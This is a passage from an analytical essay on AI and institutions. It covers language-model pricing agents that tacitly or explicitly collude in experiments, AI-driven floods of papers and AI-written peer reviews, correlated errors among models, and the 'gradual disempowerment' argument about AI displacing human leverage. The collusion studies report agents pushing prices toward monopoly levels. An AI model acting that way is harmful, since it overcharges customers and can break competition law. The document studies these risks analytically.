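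But at a middle setting, the programs' learning took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is more than 2,000 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. The programs began raising prices much earlier.

Language models don't have to learn from scratch. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in the same kind of market for only 300 rounds. Two agents, one for each firm, received the price history and an instruction to maximize long-run profit. Their prices rose well above the competitive level. Under one version of the instructions, total profits came close to a monopoly's. Prices were lower under a second version, which included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, but they were still above the competitive level. In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues report that the results also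 hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2.

Reasoning about price wars partly caused the higher prices. Fish and colleagues reran rounds of the experiment after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. However, the agents punished price cuts only mildly. Under the instructions that produced the higher prices, a one-dollar cut by a rival was associated with an agent cutting its own price by only about ten cents in the next round.

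This leaves some doubt about whether the agents were reasoning well or just timid. If they were timid, better models might undercut more often. The results for GPT-5.2 are evidence against this, as is a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu that Fish and colleagues describe. Managers with weaker reasoning skills were more eager to undercut competitors, overestimated how much they would gain from it and ended up in more price wars. Customers seem to have benefited from these mistakes, so an AI adviser that corrected them would be bad for customers.

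### Is a pricing agent that avoids price wars aligned?

The pricing agent is probably aligned under the per-model definition. The merchant asked for long-run profit, and the agent made a reasonable forecast of how a rival would react. Every price it posts is a genuine offer, and in most countries a human shopkeeper could legally make the same choice. Customers would therefore still be overcharged even if each agent served its firm perfectly.

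Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. A model that followed sensible principles would refuse to collude this explicitly, because agreeing on prices with a competitor is illegal in many countries.

Some merchants want high profits but don't want to charge more than a competitive price. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant of this kind asking the assistant whether it would collude. When they put the question to ChatGPT in October 2024, the reply was no. Several such merchants could still end up with high prices, even if everyone acted in good faith. One could call the agents misaligned because the merchants didn't intend this, but an agent that undercut its rivals on principle would earn less for its owner, and many owners would replace it.

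AI could also help buyers, since a shopping assistant can compare far more offers than a person can. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of such assistants, harming consumers. That harm depends on the assistants' biases, so less biased assistants would be harder to exploit.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

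Most of these experiments put two very similar agents in a simple market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents and the number of sellers. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximize profit over a long period.

| Who sets the prices | Price above the competitive level |
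|---|---|
| Two patient agents on the same model | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| An agent with full data on rivals' prices and one with less | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile because real firms differ in their goals, data and software. Fish and colleagues had found that the collusion they observed persisted when firms used different pricing agents or received instructions to discount the future. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because customers still paid several per cent too much in most of Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs. Whether real firms are more like the first row of the table or the fifth depends on how many buy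 similar systems and give them similar instructions.

The table shows that the overcharge nearly disappeared with five sellers, so high profits could attract enough new competitors to bring prices down. But adding a third seller did not help in this experiment, and a small town is unlikely to have five petrol stations. Language-model firms can also avoid competing altogether. In another experiment that *Institutional AI* describes, firms with lasting memory specialized in different products and divided the market without communicating directly.

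The best field evidence comes from programs older than today's language models. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), research on German petrol stations found that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software were only forecasting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. Other researchers found price movements on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion.

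There is much less evidence about language models. Keppo and colleagues say that firms began using them for pricing too recently for there to be enough useful public data, although Delta Air Lines already sets some of its domestic fares with generative AI. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind raised their markups faster than other firms. That could reflect collusion, but AI may instead have helped each firm find customers willing to pay more.

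Pricing software can also make markets more competitive. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes evidence that landlords who use it adjust rents faster, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, firms with better forecasts are also more tempted to cheat on a cartel when they expect high demand. In Hayek's terms, a rent that follows local conditions conveys more knowledge of them. These benefits have to be weighed against any increase in the average rent.

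### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Calvano and colleagues point out that tacit collusion between algorithms would escape a policy that targets only explicit agreements between competitors. Enforcers have an easier case when firms share information. The US Justice Department focused on information sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues' finding supports that reasoning, since the overcharge fell from 22% to 7% when one agent knew less about its rival's past prices.

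According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, language models raise a problem that doesn't depend on shared data. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment saw only their own results and their rival's posted prices. Hiding those prices from competitors would generally mean hiding them from customers too.

Regulators could hold firms responsible for understanding their software. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a firm that checked its instructions might find nothing wrong with them. The instructions that produced near-monopoly profits told the agent to explore many pricing strategies and avoid actions that "undermine profitability", which most shopkeepers would consider ordinary advice.

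## Science: more papers than reviewers can check, and reviewers who share errors

Science depends more than most markets do on people who check claims before others act on them. Someone who buys stale bread finds out when they eat it, but a scientist who relies on a mistaken paper may spend two years on experiments before finding out, and meanwhile the paper's author gets credit for it.

### How scientists find one another's mistakes

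In a 1942 essay, Merton described **organized skepticism** as a norm of science, meaning that scientists should withhold belief until they have examined the evidence, whoever makes the claim. Scientists are often too fond of their own ideas to question them well, so scientific institutions give that job to other people.

Suppose a biologist reports that a compound slows the growth of liver cancer cells, but cells of another type have contaminated the dishes. Before publishing the paper, a journal's editor asks two or three other biologists to look for problems, a step called peer review. One of them may ask how the author confirmed what the cells were. If nobody asks, another laboratory may later repeat the experiment with uncontaminated cells and see no effect. The journal can then retract the paper, which warns readers not to rely on it.

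Peer review is newer than many people assume. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *More Versus Better* that *Nature* began requiring outside review of every article only in 1973, and *The Lancet* only in 1976. Most reviewers are anonymous volunteers.

Parts of this system worked badly long before ChatGPT. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Experiments fail far more often than that figure suggests. When psychology journals promised to publish studies whatever they found, 44% of the studies reported positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Replications were rare and often failed. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments and got a statistically significant result in 36% of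 them, although 97% of the originals had reported one.

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, and Lee reports that the retraction rate had more than tripled in a decade. The increase could mean more bad papers or better detection, so we can't tell from it alone whether science was getting better at correcting itself.

### More papers from the same researchers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of chatbots in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They built a detector based on how GPT-3.5 rewrites abstracts. They assumed each author began using AI with the first abstract the detector flagged, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors it never flagged.

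After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, a biology repository, and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. It ranged from 23.7% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, presumably because writing in English had taken the latter group more effort.

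These figures are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the month before an author's first flagged abstract has no flagged abstracts by definition, and authors are more likely to avoid a flag in a month when they post little. Suppose an author's papers appear at random times and the detector flags a fifth of them at random. Output in the month before the first flag will then average a fifth below normal, and the return to normal will look like a 25% gain. When Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data", the apparent gain was about as large.

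Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, acknowledge the distortion but find a gain after removing it. A deliberately cautious method puts the gain at about 7%. Another puts it at 17% to 25% by comparing the first halves of 2022 and 2024 for authors flagged in between, but it has no comparison group. The researchers now defend the direction of the effect rather than its size.

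The preprints in the study stop in June 2024, and submissions have grown a lot since then. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Submissions had already doubled in the eight years to 2024, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause, but the latest doubling took only two years.

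### Two papers a month

Boboris explains that before AI, people could only write papers so fast, and arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who went well beyond the usual pace. The time needed for writing had protected the moderators, much as it protected the environmental agency. On 1 October 2026, arXiv replaced this protection with a limit of two new papers a month per submitter, as a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

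The total did not fall. ArXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1%. The limit may have slowed growth, but one month is too little to tell. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The rule also doesn't limit growth in the number of people who submit.

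Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science on record now depends on how many hours volunteers have rather than how much science people do. Researchers with automated laboratories and AI agents can sometimes go from question to result in days, and a limit on the number of papers delays their sound work along with thin papers. But arXiv's moderators don't have the time to tell the two apart.

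### When good prose stops meaning anything

Reviewers and editors have always used shortcuts, including judging a paper by how well it is written. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers with no sign of AI, more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship reversed. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These scores are a useful check because the main measure was rough. It counted only papers published by June 2024, and many good papers take longer.

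Polished prose used to be a signal because it took effort, as a tailored job application did. Checking a paper for accuracy would not restore that signal, which was also unfair because it favoured native English speakers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely on the author's reputation or university, which would be worse for newcomers and would undo some of the help AI has given people who write in a second language.

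### One journal's submissions

Most studies of AI in science can cover only the papers that authors posted or journals accepted. Gartenberg and colleagues had access to everything sent to *Organization Science*, a management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on lawsuits, on 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews.

The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. Submissions with little or no AI writing declined, so AI-assisted ones account for the whole increase. The prose also became harder to read. By January 2026, scores on a standard readability formula had fallen by 1.28 standard deviations in five years. The formula counts only sentence length and syllables, but heavily AI-written abstracts also contained more jargon, though less hedging and fewer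 passives.

The journal's editors reject many papers without sending them to reviewers. After ChatGPT's release, their decisions varied sharply with the amount of AI writing in the abstract.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

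Light use of AI did no harm, but heavy use went with much worse results. Gartenberg and colleagues doubt that editors were simply punishing AI use, since the editors probably didn't recognize it. But when the researchers compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. The worse results may therefore be due more to who submits heavily AI-written papers than to what AI does to the papers.

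Many business schools reward publication in the 24 leading journals on a list that the University of Texas at Dallas has used for rankings since 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools that had published much more in these journals after the list appeared with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less. After ChatGPT came out, annual submissions per school rose by about one more in the first group than in the second, and nearly all of the extra papers had AI scores above 15%. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of incentives is indirect, but the result fits the explanation that when universities count papers, researchers want to produce more of them and AI assistants help them do so.

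So far the journal has kept up by recruiting more volunteers. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Some deputies handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all the articles it publishes still show little AI writing. But rejected papers can go elsewhere, and other journals have already published 1.9% of those with the highest AI scores, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest. That 1.9% is only about eight papers, too few to conclude much from.

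Better AI might remove much of this burden, because most of the extra papers seem to be weak and a better assistant could tell some authors so. But some would remain, because a careful, correct paper on a minor question takes as long to review as an important one, and universities that count papers reward both.

### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers are also short of time, and more than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* contain some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. Heavily AI-written reviews also raised more similar topics. These reviews had no detectable influence on which papers the editors rejected, perhaps because editors ignored them and relied more on their own judgment.

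Submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 for the 2024 conference to nearly 20,000 for the 2026 one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the official 2026 totals as 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about four reviews per paper. According to Lee, Pangram's makers ran their detector on 75,800 of the reviews and flagged 21% as entirely AI-written. If the flagged reviews were distributed randomly, about 61% of papers had at least one and 20% had two or more.

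Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers can make things worse even when each behaves sensibly. Authors choose between safe papers that satisfy reviewers' usual demands and riskier, exploratory ones. Reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgments from surface features. Once enough reviews are quick, authors do better by writing safe papers. Those papers take little effort to produce, and their number adds to the workload, so reviewers do better by judging quickly once enough papers are safe.

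Suppose both tipping points are at 50%. If 30% of papers are safe and 30% of reviews are quick, both shares shrink and careful science becomes the norm. If both start at 70%, they grow under the same rules until hardly anyone explores or checks. No one can reverse this alone, because a reviewer who starts checking carefully gives up hours for little reward, and an author who takes a risk faces reviewers too hurried to see the value of the work.

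The model shows that such a trap is possible, not that any conference is in one. Liu and colleagues did not estimate where the tipping points lie, and they note that recruiting more reviewers can prevent hurried reviews even when papers are easy to produce. *Organization Science* has taken roughly this approach. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 230 publications and records, found good evidence that AI has increased both the production of papers and the automation of reviews. It found much less evidence about how authors adapt to new rules or how today's papers and reviews will affect later science.

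### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Journals ask for several reviews because one reviewer may see what another misses. Suppose a paper has a flaw that any single reviewer misses 30% of the time. If three reviewers judge independently, all of them miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all of them miss it 30% of the time, and the second and third reviews add nothing. Mistakes that several checkers share are called **correlated errors**, and when they are common, adding checkers catches few extra flaws.

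Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Correlation measures how much their errors overlap, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. The middle column below uses 0.39, the correlation one experiment found for language models. Its figures are calculated as if the reviewers all reached the same verdict in 39% of cases and judged independently in the rest.

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw: independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
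|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 13% | 30% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 12% | 30% |

With a correlation of 0.39, going from three reviewers to nine barely helps.

The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and worked out how many independent judges the nine models were worth:

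effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%.

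Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even when different companies had made them.

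These two experiments may overstate how often models share errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with the best models. Kohli's sentence pairs also included many on which people disagree. Neither experiment tested models on scientific papers. People who trained in the same field share blind spots as well, although Kohli's figures for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges, suggest that people share fewer than models do.

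AI can cause a review panel to miss more flaws even as it makes each reviewer more accurate. Suppose a journal's three reviewers each miss a flaw 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, so all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they all start to rely on the same assistant, which misses the flaw only 10% of the time, each reviewer improves, but all three now miss it together 10% of the time. Anyone who tested the assistant against a single reviewer would still recommend it. If the journal instead kept its three independent reviewers and added the assistant as a fourth, the flaw would get through only 0.27% of the time, provided the assistant's errors were unrelated to theirs.

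This harm would disappear if the assistant never missed anything, so it is not strictly independent of alignment. But a well-behaved model can still cause it. Every sentence in the three reviews might be true and useful, and the assistant might meet every standard its developer set, yet the journal would still lose the chance that one reviewer would notice something the others did not.

The author may have used a similar model as well. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could therefore let through the errors that an AI co-author was most likely to make.

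Shared preferences matter as well as shared errors. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human assessors tended to select the proposals that people rated as more novel, while GPT-4o did not. An unusual proposal that one human panel rejects may succeed with another. If every funder consulted the same model, a second application would be less likely to get a different result.

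Studies so far show little sign that AI has made science more uniform. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines about 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025 in five broad disciplines and interprets the results as consistent with a resilient scientific culture. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI cited a wider range of work, including more books and more recent papers. Both studies looked at what scientists write and cite, but neither measured which errors their reviewers miss.

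### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking can keep pace with writing even when AI writes the proofs, because a computer can do the checking. A proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, spells out every definition and step formally. A small core program then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Good prose and the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof don't affect the result, because the check doesn't depend on whether a step seems plausible. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that usually takes much less reading than the proof itself.

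Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, says that reviewers judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether it is valid. Lean can check only whether it is valid. Even if a perfect AI produced a thousand correct theorems a day, somebody would still have to decide which ones deserved attention. That is a much smaller danger than having fifty false theorems among the thousand.

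Outside mathematics, AI can find errors in papers, but not yet reliably. Ma cites tests in which AI systems caught far too few of the serious errors in manuscripts to serve as a filter. Limited information is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of AI-generated research in which checkers identified problems with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone, and 81.5% when they also saw records of how the work was done. Authors could supply such records routinely. The tests also predate the strongest current models, which may do better.

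Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap, because one improved model can write any number of papers and each paper needs its own check. This argument is weaker where checks are automated, because they can also run any number of times, as proof checks do in Lean. The gap persists where a check needs something software can't supply, such as a new experiment.

If AI makes the earlier stages of research easier, the bottleneck in such fields should move to testing. A laboratory that used to generate ten hypotheses a year and test five might generate fifty and still test five. A backlog of untested ideas is harmless as long as nobody treats them as findings.

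### Which fields are most exposed

How exposed a field is depends largely on how much work it takes to check a paper compared with writing one, and on whether the check depends on anyone's judgment. Mathematics is well protected where authors write their proofs in Lean. Mainly computational work comes next, if authors share their code and data, because a computer can then rerun the analysis overnight. Rerunning it will reveal a wrong number but not a badly chosen question.

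Laboratory biology and medicine are more exposed. AI has made their papers faster to write, but cells grow no faster than before and a clinical trial can still take years. The text of the liver cancer paper may contain no trace of the contamination, so even a better reviewer or reviewing program might miss it. Companies discover some errors when they try to turn a finding into a drug, but this is slow and expensive.

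Management research and similar parts of the social sciences have even less protection. Reviewers there judge many papers mostly by reading them, replications are uncommon, and no one may ever notice that a theory of how firms behave is wrong. Researchers in these fields also face strong pressure to publish, and their papers rely heavily on prose. Survey articles, which summarize other papers in any field, are vulnerable for the same reason. Ma reports that since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted survey articles only after peer review.

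Machine learning should be one of the safer fields because other researchers can often rerun its experiments, but this gives little protection if nobody reruns them before others build on the results. The field's largest conferences decide on thousands of papers at once, and reviewers seldom have time to rerun anything.

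## Institutions that no longer depend on human participation

Courts, markets and journals can fail because nobody notices an error, or because nobody who could fix it has a reason to. Suppose a city's laboratory finds lead in the tap water of one district. Even a mayor who cares nothing for the residents has reasons to replace the pipes. Sick people miss work, employers complain, families move away and stop paying taxes, and those who stay can vote. If machines did most of the work and their owners paid most of the taxes, the laboratory would still detect lead as accurately as before, but the mayor would have little reason except the vote to replace the pipes.

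*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove such reasons across a whole society. **Gradual disempowerment** is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent, and even end in human extinction, without any AI system seizing power.

### Why institutions have needed people

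The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without meaning to, because the systems can't run without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

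Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of it for more than a century. Firms make what people will buy, and people have money to spend because firms need their work. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wants skilled workers and a willing army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even harmful beliefs depend on people, since a belief that ruins every community that adopts it will eventually die out.

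AI could end institutions' dependence on human participation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the jobs they would otherwise move to. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that did so would fear falling behind other states. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills for work they expected machines to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

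An institution that can function without people has less reason to correct the mistakes that hurt them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable while a growing share of the economy serves purposes other than theirs. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both could happen even if each AI system successfully pursued the goals it was given.

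### Finding an error and wanting to fix it

People take jobs to earn a living, and states collect taxes to fund their spending. Both practices also give citizens leverage, which responsive government partly depends on, although neither exists for that purpose. In Merton's functionalist terms, this leverage is a latent function of work and taxation. AI can take over the manifest functions, by producing the goods and generating the revenue, without anyone noticing that citizens have lost their leverage.

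The argument concerns the motive to correct errors more than the capacity to find them. The model of uncorrected errors assumed that a court corrects every error it detects, as long as it has the capacity. Suppose instead that it corrects only a share *w* of them, because the others hurt people whom it can safely ignore. If the court has enough capacity, the stock then settles at *a* divided by *r* times *w*. With the same 80 new errors a month, the results are:

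| Share of errors detected (r) | Share of those corrected (w) | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 640 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 320 |

In the last row, the court detects every error with AI's help, yet twice as many wrong judgments stand as in the first row. A test of how well the AI finds errors would show the improvement in detection but not the increase in wrong judgments that stand.

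A motive to protect people is also not enough without accurate information. According to an essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, provincial statistics in Maoist China systematically exaggerated the harvests. The state depended on farmers for its food, but the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved.

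### From the payroll to the police

Suppose a country's banks and insurers replace most of their office staff with AI, and other employers follow. Better alignment would not prevent this and might speed it up, since firms delegate more readily to software they trust. The government would then collect less of its tax from wages and more from the profits of a few large AI operators, whether or not the AI is aligned.

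The finance ministry now worries most about keeping those operators in the country, and the operators' AI lobbyists send the ministry a briefing on every bill. An aligned lobbyist would refuse to bribe or mislead a minister. That would prevent some of the worst abuses, but the lobbyist could still truthfully tell the minister that its company pays a fifth of the country's taxes.

The government next automates its offices and much of its police force. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human officials use discretion and that soldiers sometimes refuse orders, so a ruler cannot antagonize them too much. Alignment matters a great deal here, but its effect depends on whose intentions the systems follow. Police software that obeyed the interior minister in everything would remove this check on power. Software that obeyed only lawful orders might be a stronger check than a conscript who is afraid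 to refuse, although somebody would have to decide which orders count as lawful.

Culture then changes too. People who no longer have colleagues spend more time with AI companions and get most of their news through an assistant. Models that don't flatter or manipulate them would protect their judgment. But if each resident privately asks an assistant whether the tap water is safe and gets an accurate answer, fewer of them may meet the neighbours with whom they could have organized a protest. This would weaken resistance to the next round of automation.

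If every aligned system did what its owner wanted, a few owners would gain power and most people would lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the power to pass to the AI systems instead, partly because the systems' work would be too fast and complex for people to oversee. Competition lends this view some support because it constrains owners too, since a company that reinvests everything may outgrow one that spends money on people. But an owner with a large enough lead could ignore that pressure. With aligned AI, it is therefore more plausible that most people would lose influence than that everyone would.

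### How failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between institutions, like Luhmann's structural couplings, carry bad influences as readily as good ones. So although states regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, a healthy institution won't necessarily contain the damage from a failing one. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes.

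But the same links later helped correct the harm. In the 1990s, American states sued the tobacco companies, partly to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The law required the states to pay for this treatment whether or not they needed the smokers' work, which gave them a motive to sue. A law that makes a government pay for harm can partly replace the motive to protect people that comes from needing their work, as long as the law stays in force.

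A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they want, so firms still have a reason to serve them. But the government no longer depends on citizens' taxes, so citizens lose the leverage this gave them, and the government gains leverage over them because they live on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it is one of their strongest points because many people would try this remedy first.

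*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts the spiral with culture instead. What people read and watch shapes the values they vote by, so a distorted culture would produce bad politics, then bad regulation of the economy, then faster adoption of AI and more distortion. The paper argues that social media algorithms have already shown this effect, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, researchers replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in political polarization. The experiments could not detect slower effects, or effects on a society in which everyone uses the algorithm, but they are a reason to doubt that the first step is as well established as *Memetic Capture* suggests.

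### When an institution stops needing its own experts

Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when institutions no longer need the public. Hartzog and Silbey are more concerned with institutions ceasing to need the skill and judgment of their own staff. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another, so that institutions can no longer adapt.

Some of Hartzog and Silbey's evidence is about faulty AI. They cite a study of "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for the colleague who receives it. Of the people who received it, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy. Better AI would presumably prevent most of this resentment. They also say that models will always make up some facts and that people have to spend time catching these mistakes.

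Hartzog and Silbey's argument about expertise also applies when the AI is right. Like the trainee lawyer, experienced staff who rely on AI practise less, so they have less to teach their successors. The research they cite on this loss of skill is at an early stage, and one of the main studies relies on office workers' own reports of their effort.

Automation can also make the reasons for decisions harder to see. If an insurer's software decides which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. The rule behind the refusal is hidden in the software, so nobody disputes or improves it. This could happen even if the software applied the insurer's policy perfectly. But an AI system could also give every patient a full explanation, which a hurried clerk might not, so the harm depends on how the insurer designs and uses the system.

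Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and disobeyed orders by not passing it on. They argue that an AI system risks nothing by staying silent and has no motive to challenge its superiors. Petrov's case is a good reason to keep someone in the system who may disobey, but it is weaker evidence that software could never do so, because developers already train models to refuse some requests.

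The claim that AI rarely generates truly original ideas no longer holds. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Hartzog and Silbey also discuss a proposal to use AI to make bureaucracies more transparent. Named people would stay accountable, and staff could check that the systems worked. They reject it because people under pressure to save money or time will take shortcuts. That may well be true of many offices, but the damage then depends on budgets and management as well as on AI. An agency with enough staff and strict rules could avoid much of that damage, so "a death sentence" is too strong.

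### AI as another bureaucracy

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay makes a less dramatic comparison, treating AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, a systematic way of reorganizing relations between people. Each works by simplifying. A price reduces everything about making a loaf of bread to one number, a census puts a complicated family into one category, and a language model simplifies an enormous collection of text. This makes large-scale cooperation possible, but it always discards something, and some people lose more from that than others.

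Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every sack. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how. According to the essay, people are likely to have similar trouble describing what AI-assisted offices do to them.

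On this view, AI will solve some of an institution's problems, worsen others and create new ones. A government department often doesn't know what its own field offices know, and it could gain a lot from a language model that puts their scattered records together. But AI would handle unusual cases worse. The essay cites the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that software for grouping public comments finds common themes well but tends to miss rare, unexpected comments. In the stove consultation, such software could miss the heating engineer's letter.

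The essay also gives a reason to doubt that AI can replace officials altogether. A housing department that has to choose between repairing old flats and building new ones can't find the right answer by optimization, because people disagree about how much each is worth. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will make politics unnecessary. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that governments let AI make such choices, even if it makes them badly.

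### Were institutions on people's side before?

Kulveit and colleagues call existing systems "fairly aligned" with what people want. Much of history is evidence against this, and they concede that economies and states have produced slavery-like exploitation, persecution and genocide. Even in a rich democracy, ordinary people may have less influence than that description suggests. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. After controlling for what wealthy people and organized interests wanted, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Average citizens still got many of the policies they favoured, however, because they often wanted the same things as wealthy citizens.

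The argument still works with a weaker premise, that needing people led institutions to treat them better than they otherwise would have. But how much people stand to lose depends on which premise is true, and being needed does not always lead to better treatment. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and used violence to make them work. Being needed gives people influence when they can withhold their work by striking, leaving or refusing to serve. If they can't, it may only give those in power a reason to coerce them.

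### What oil states show

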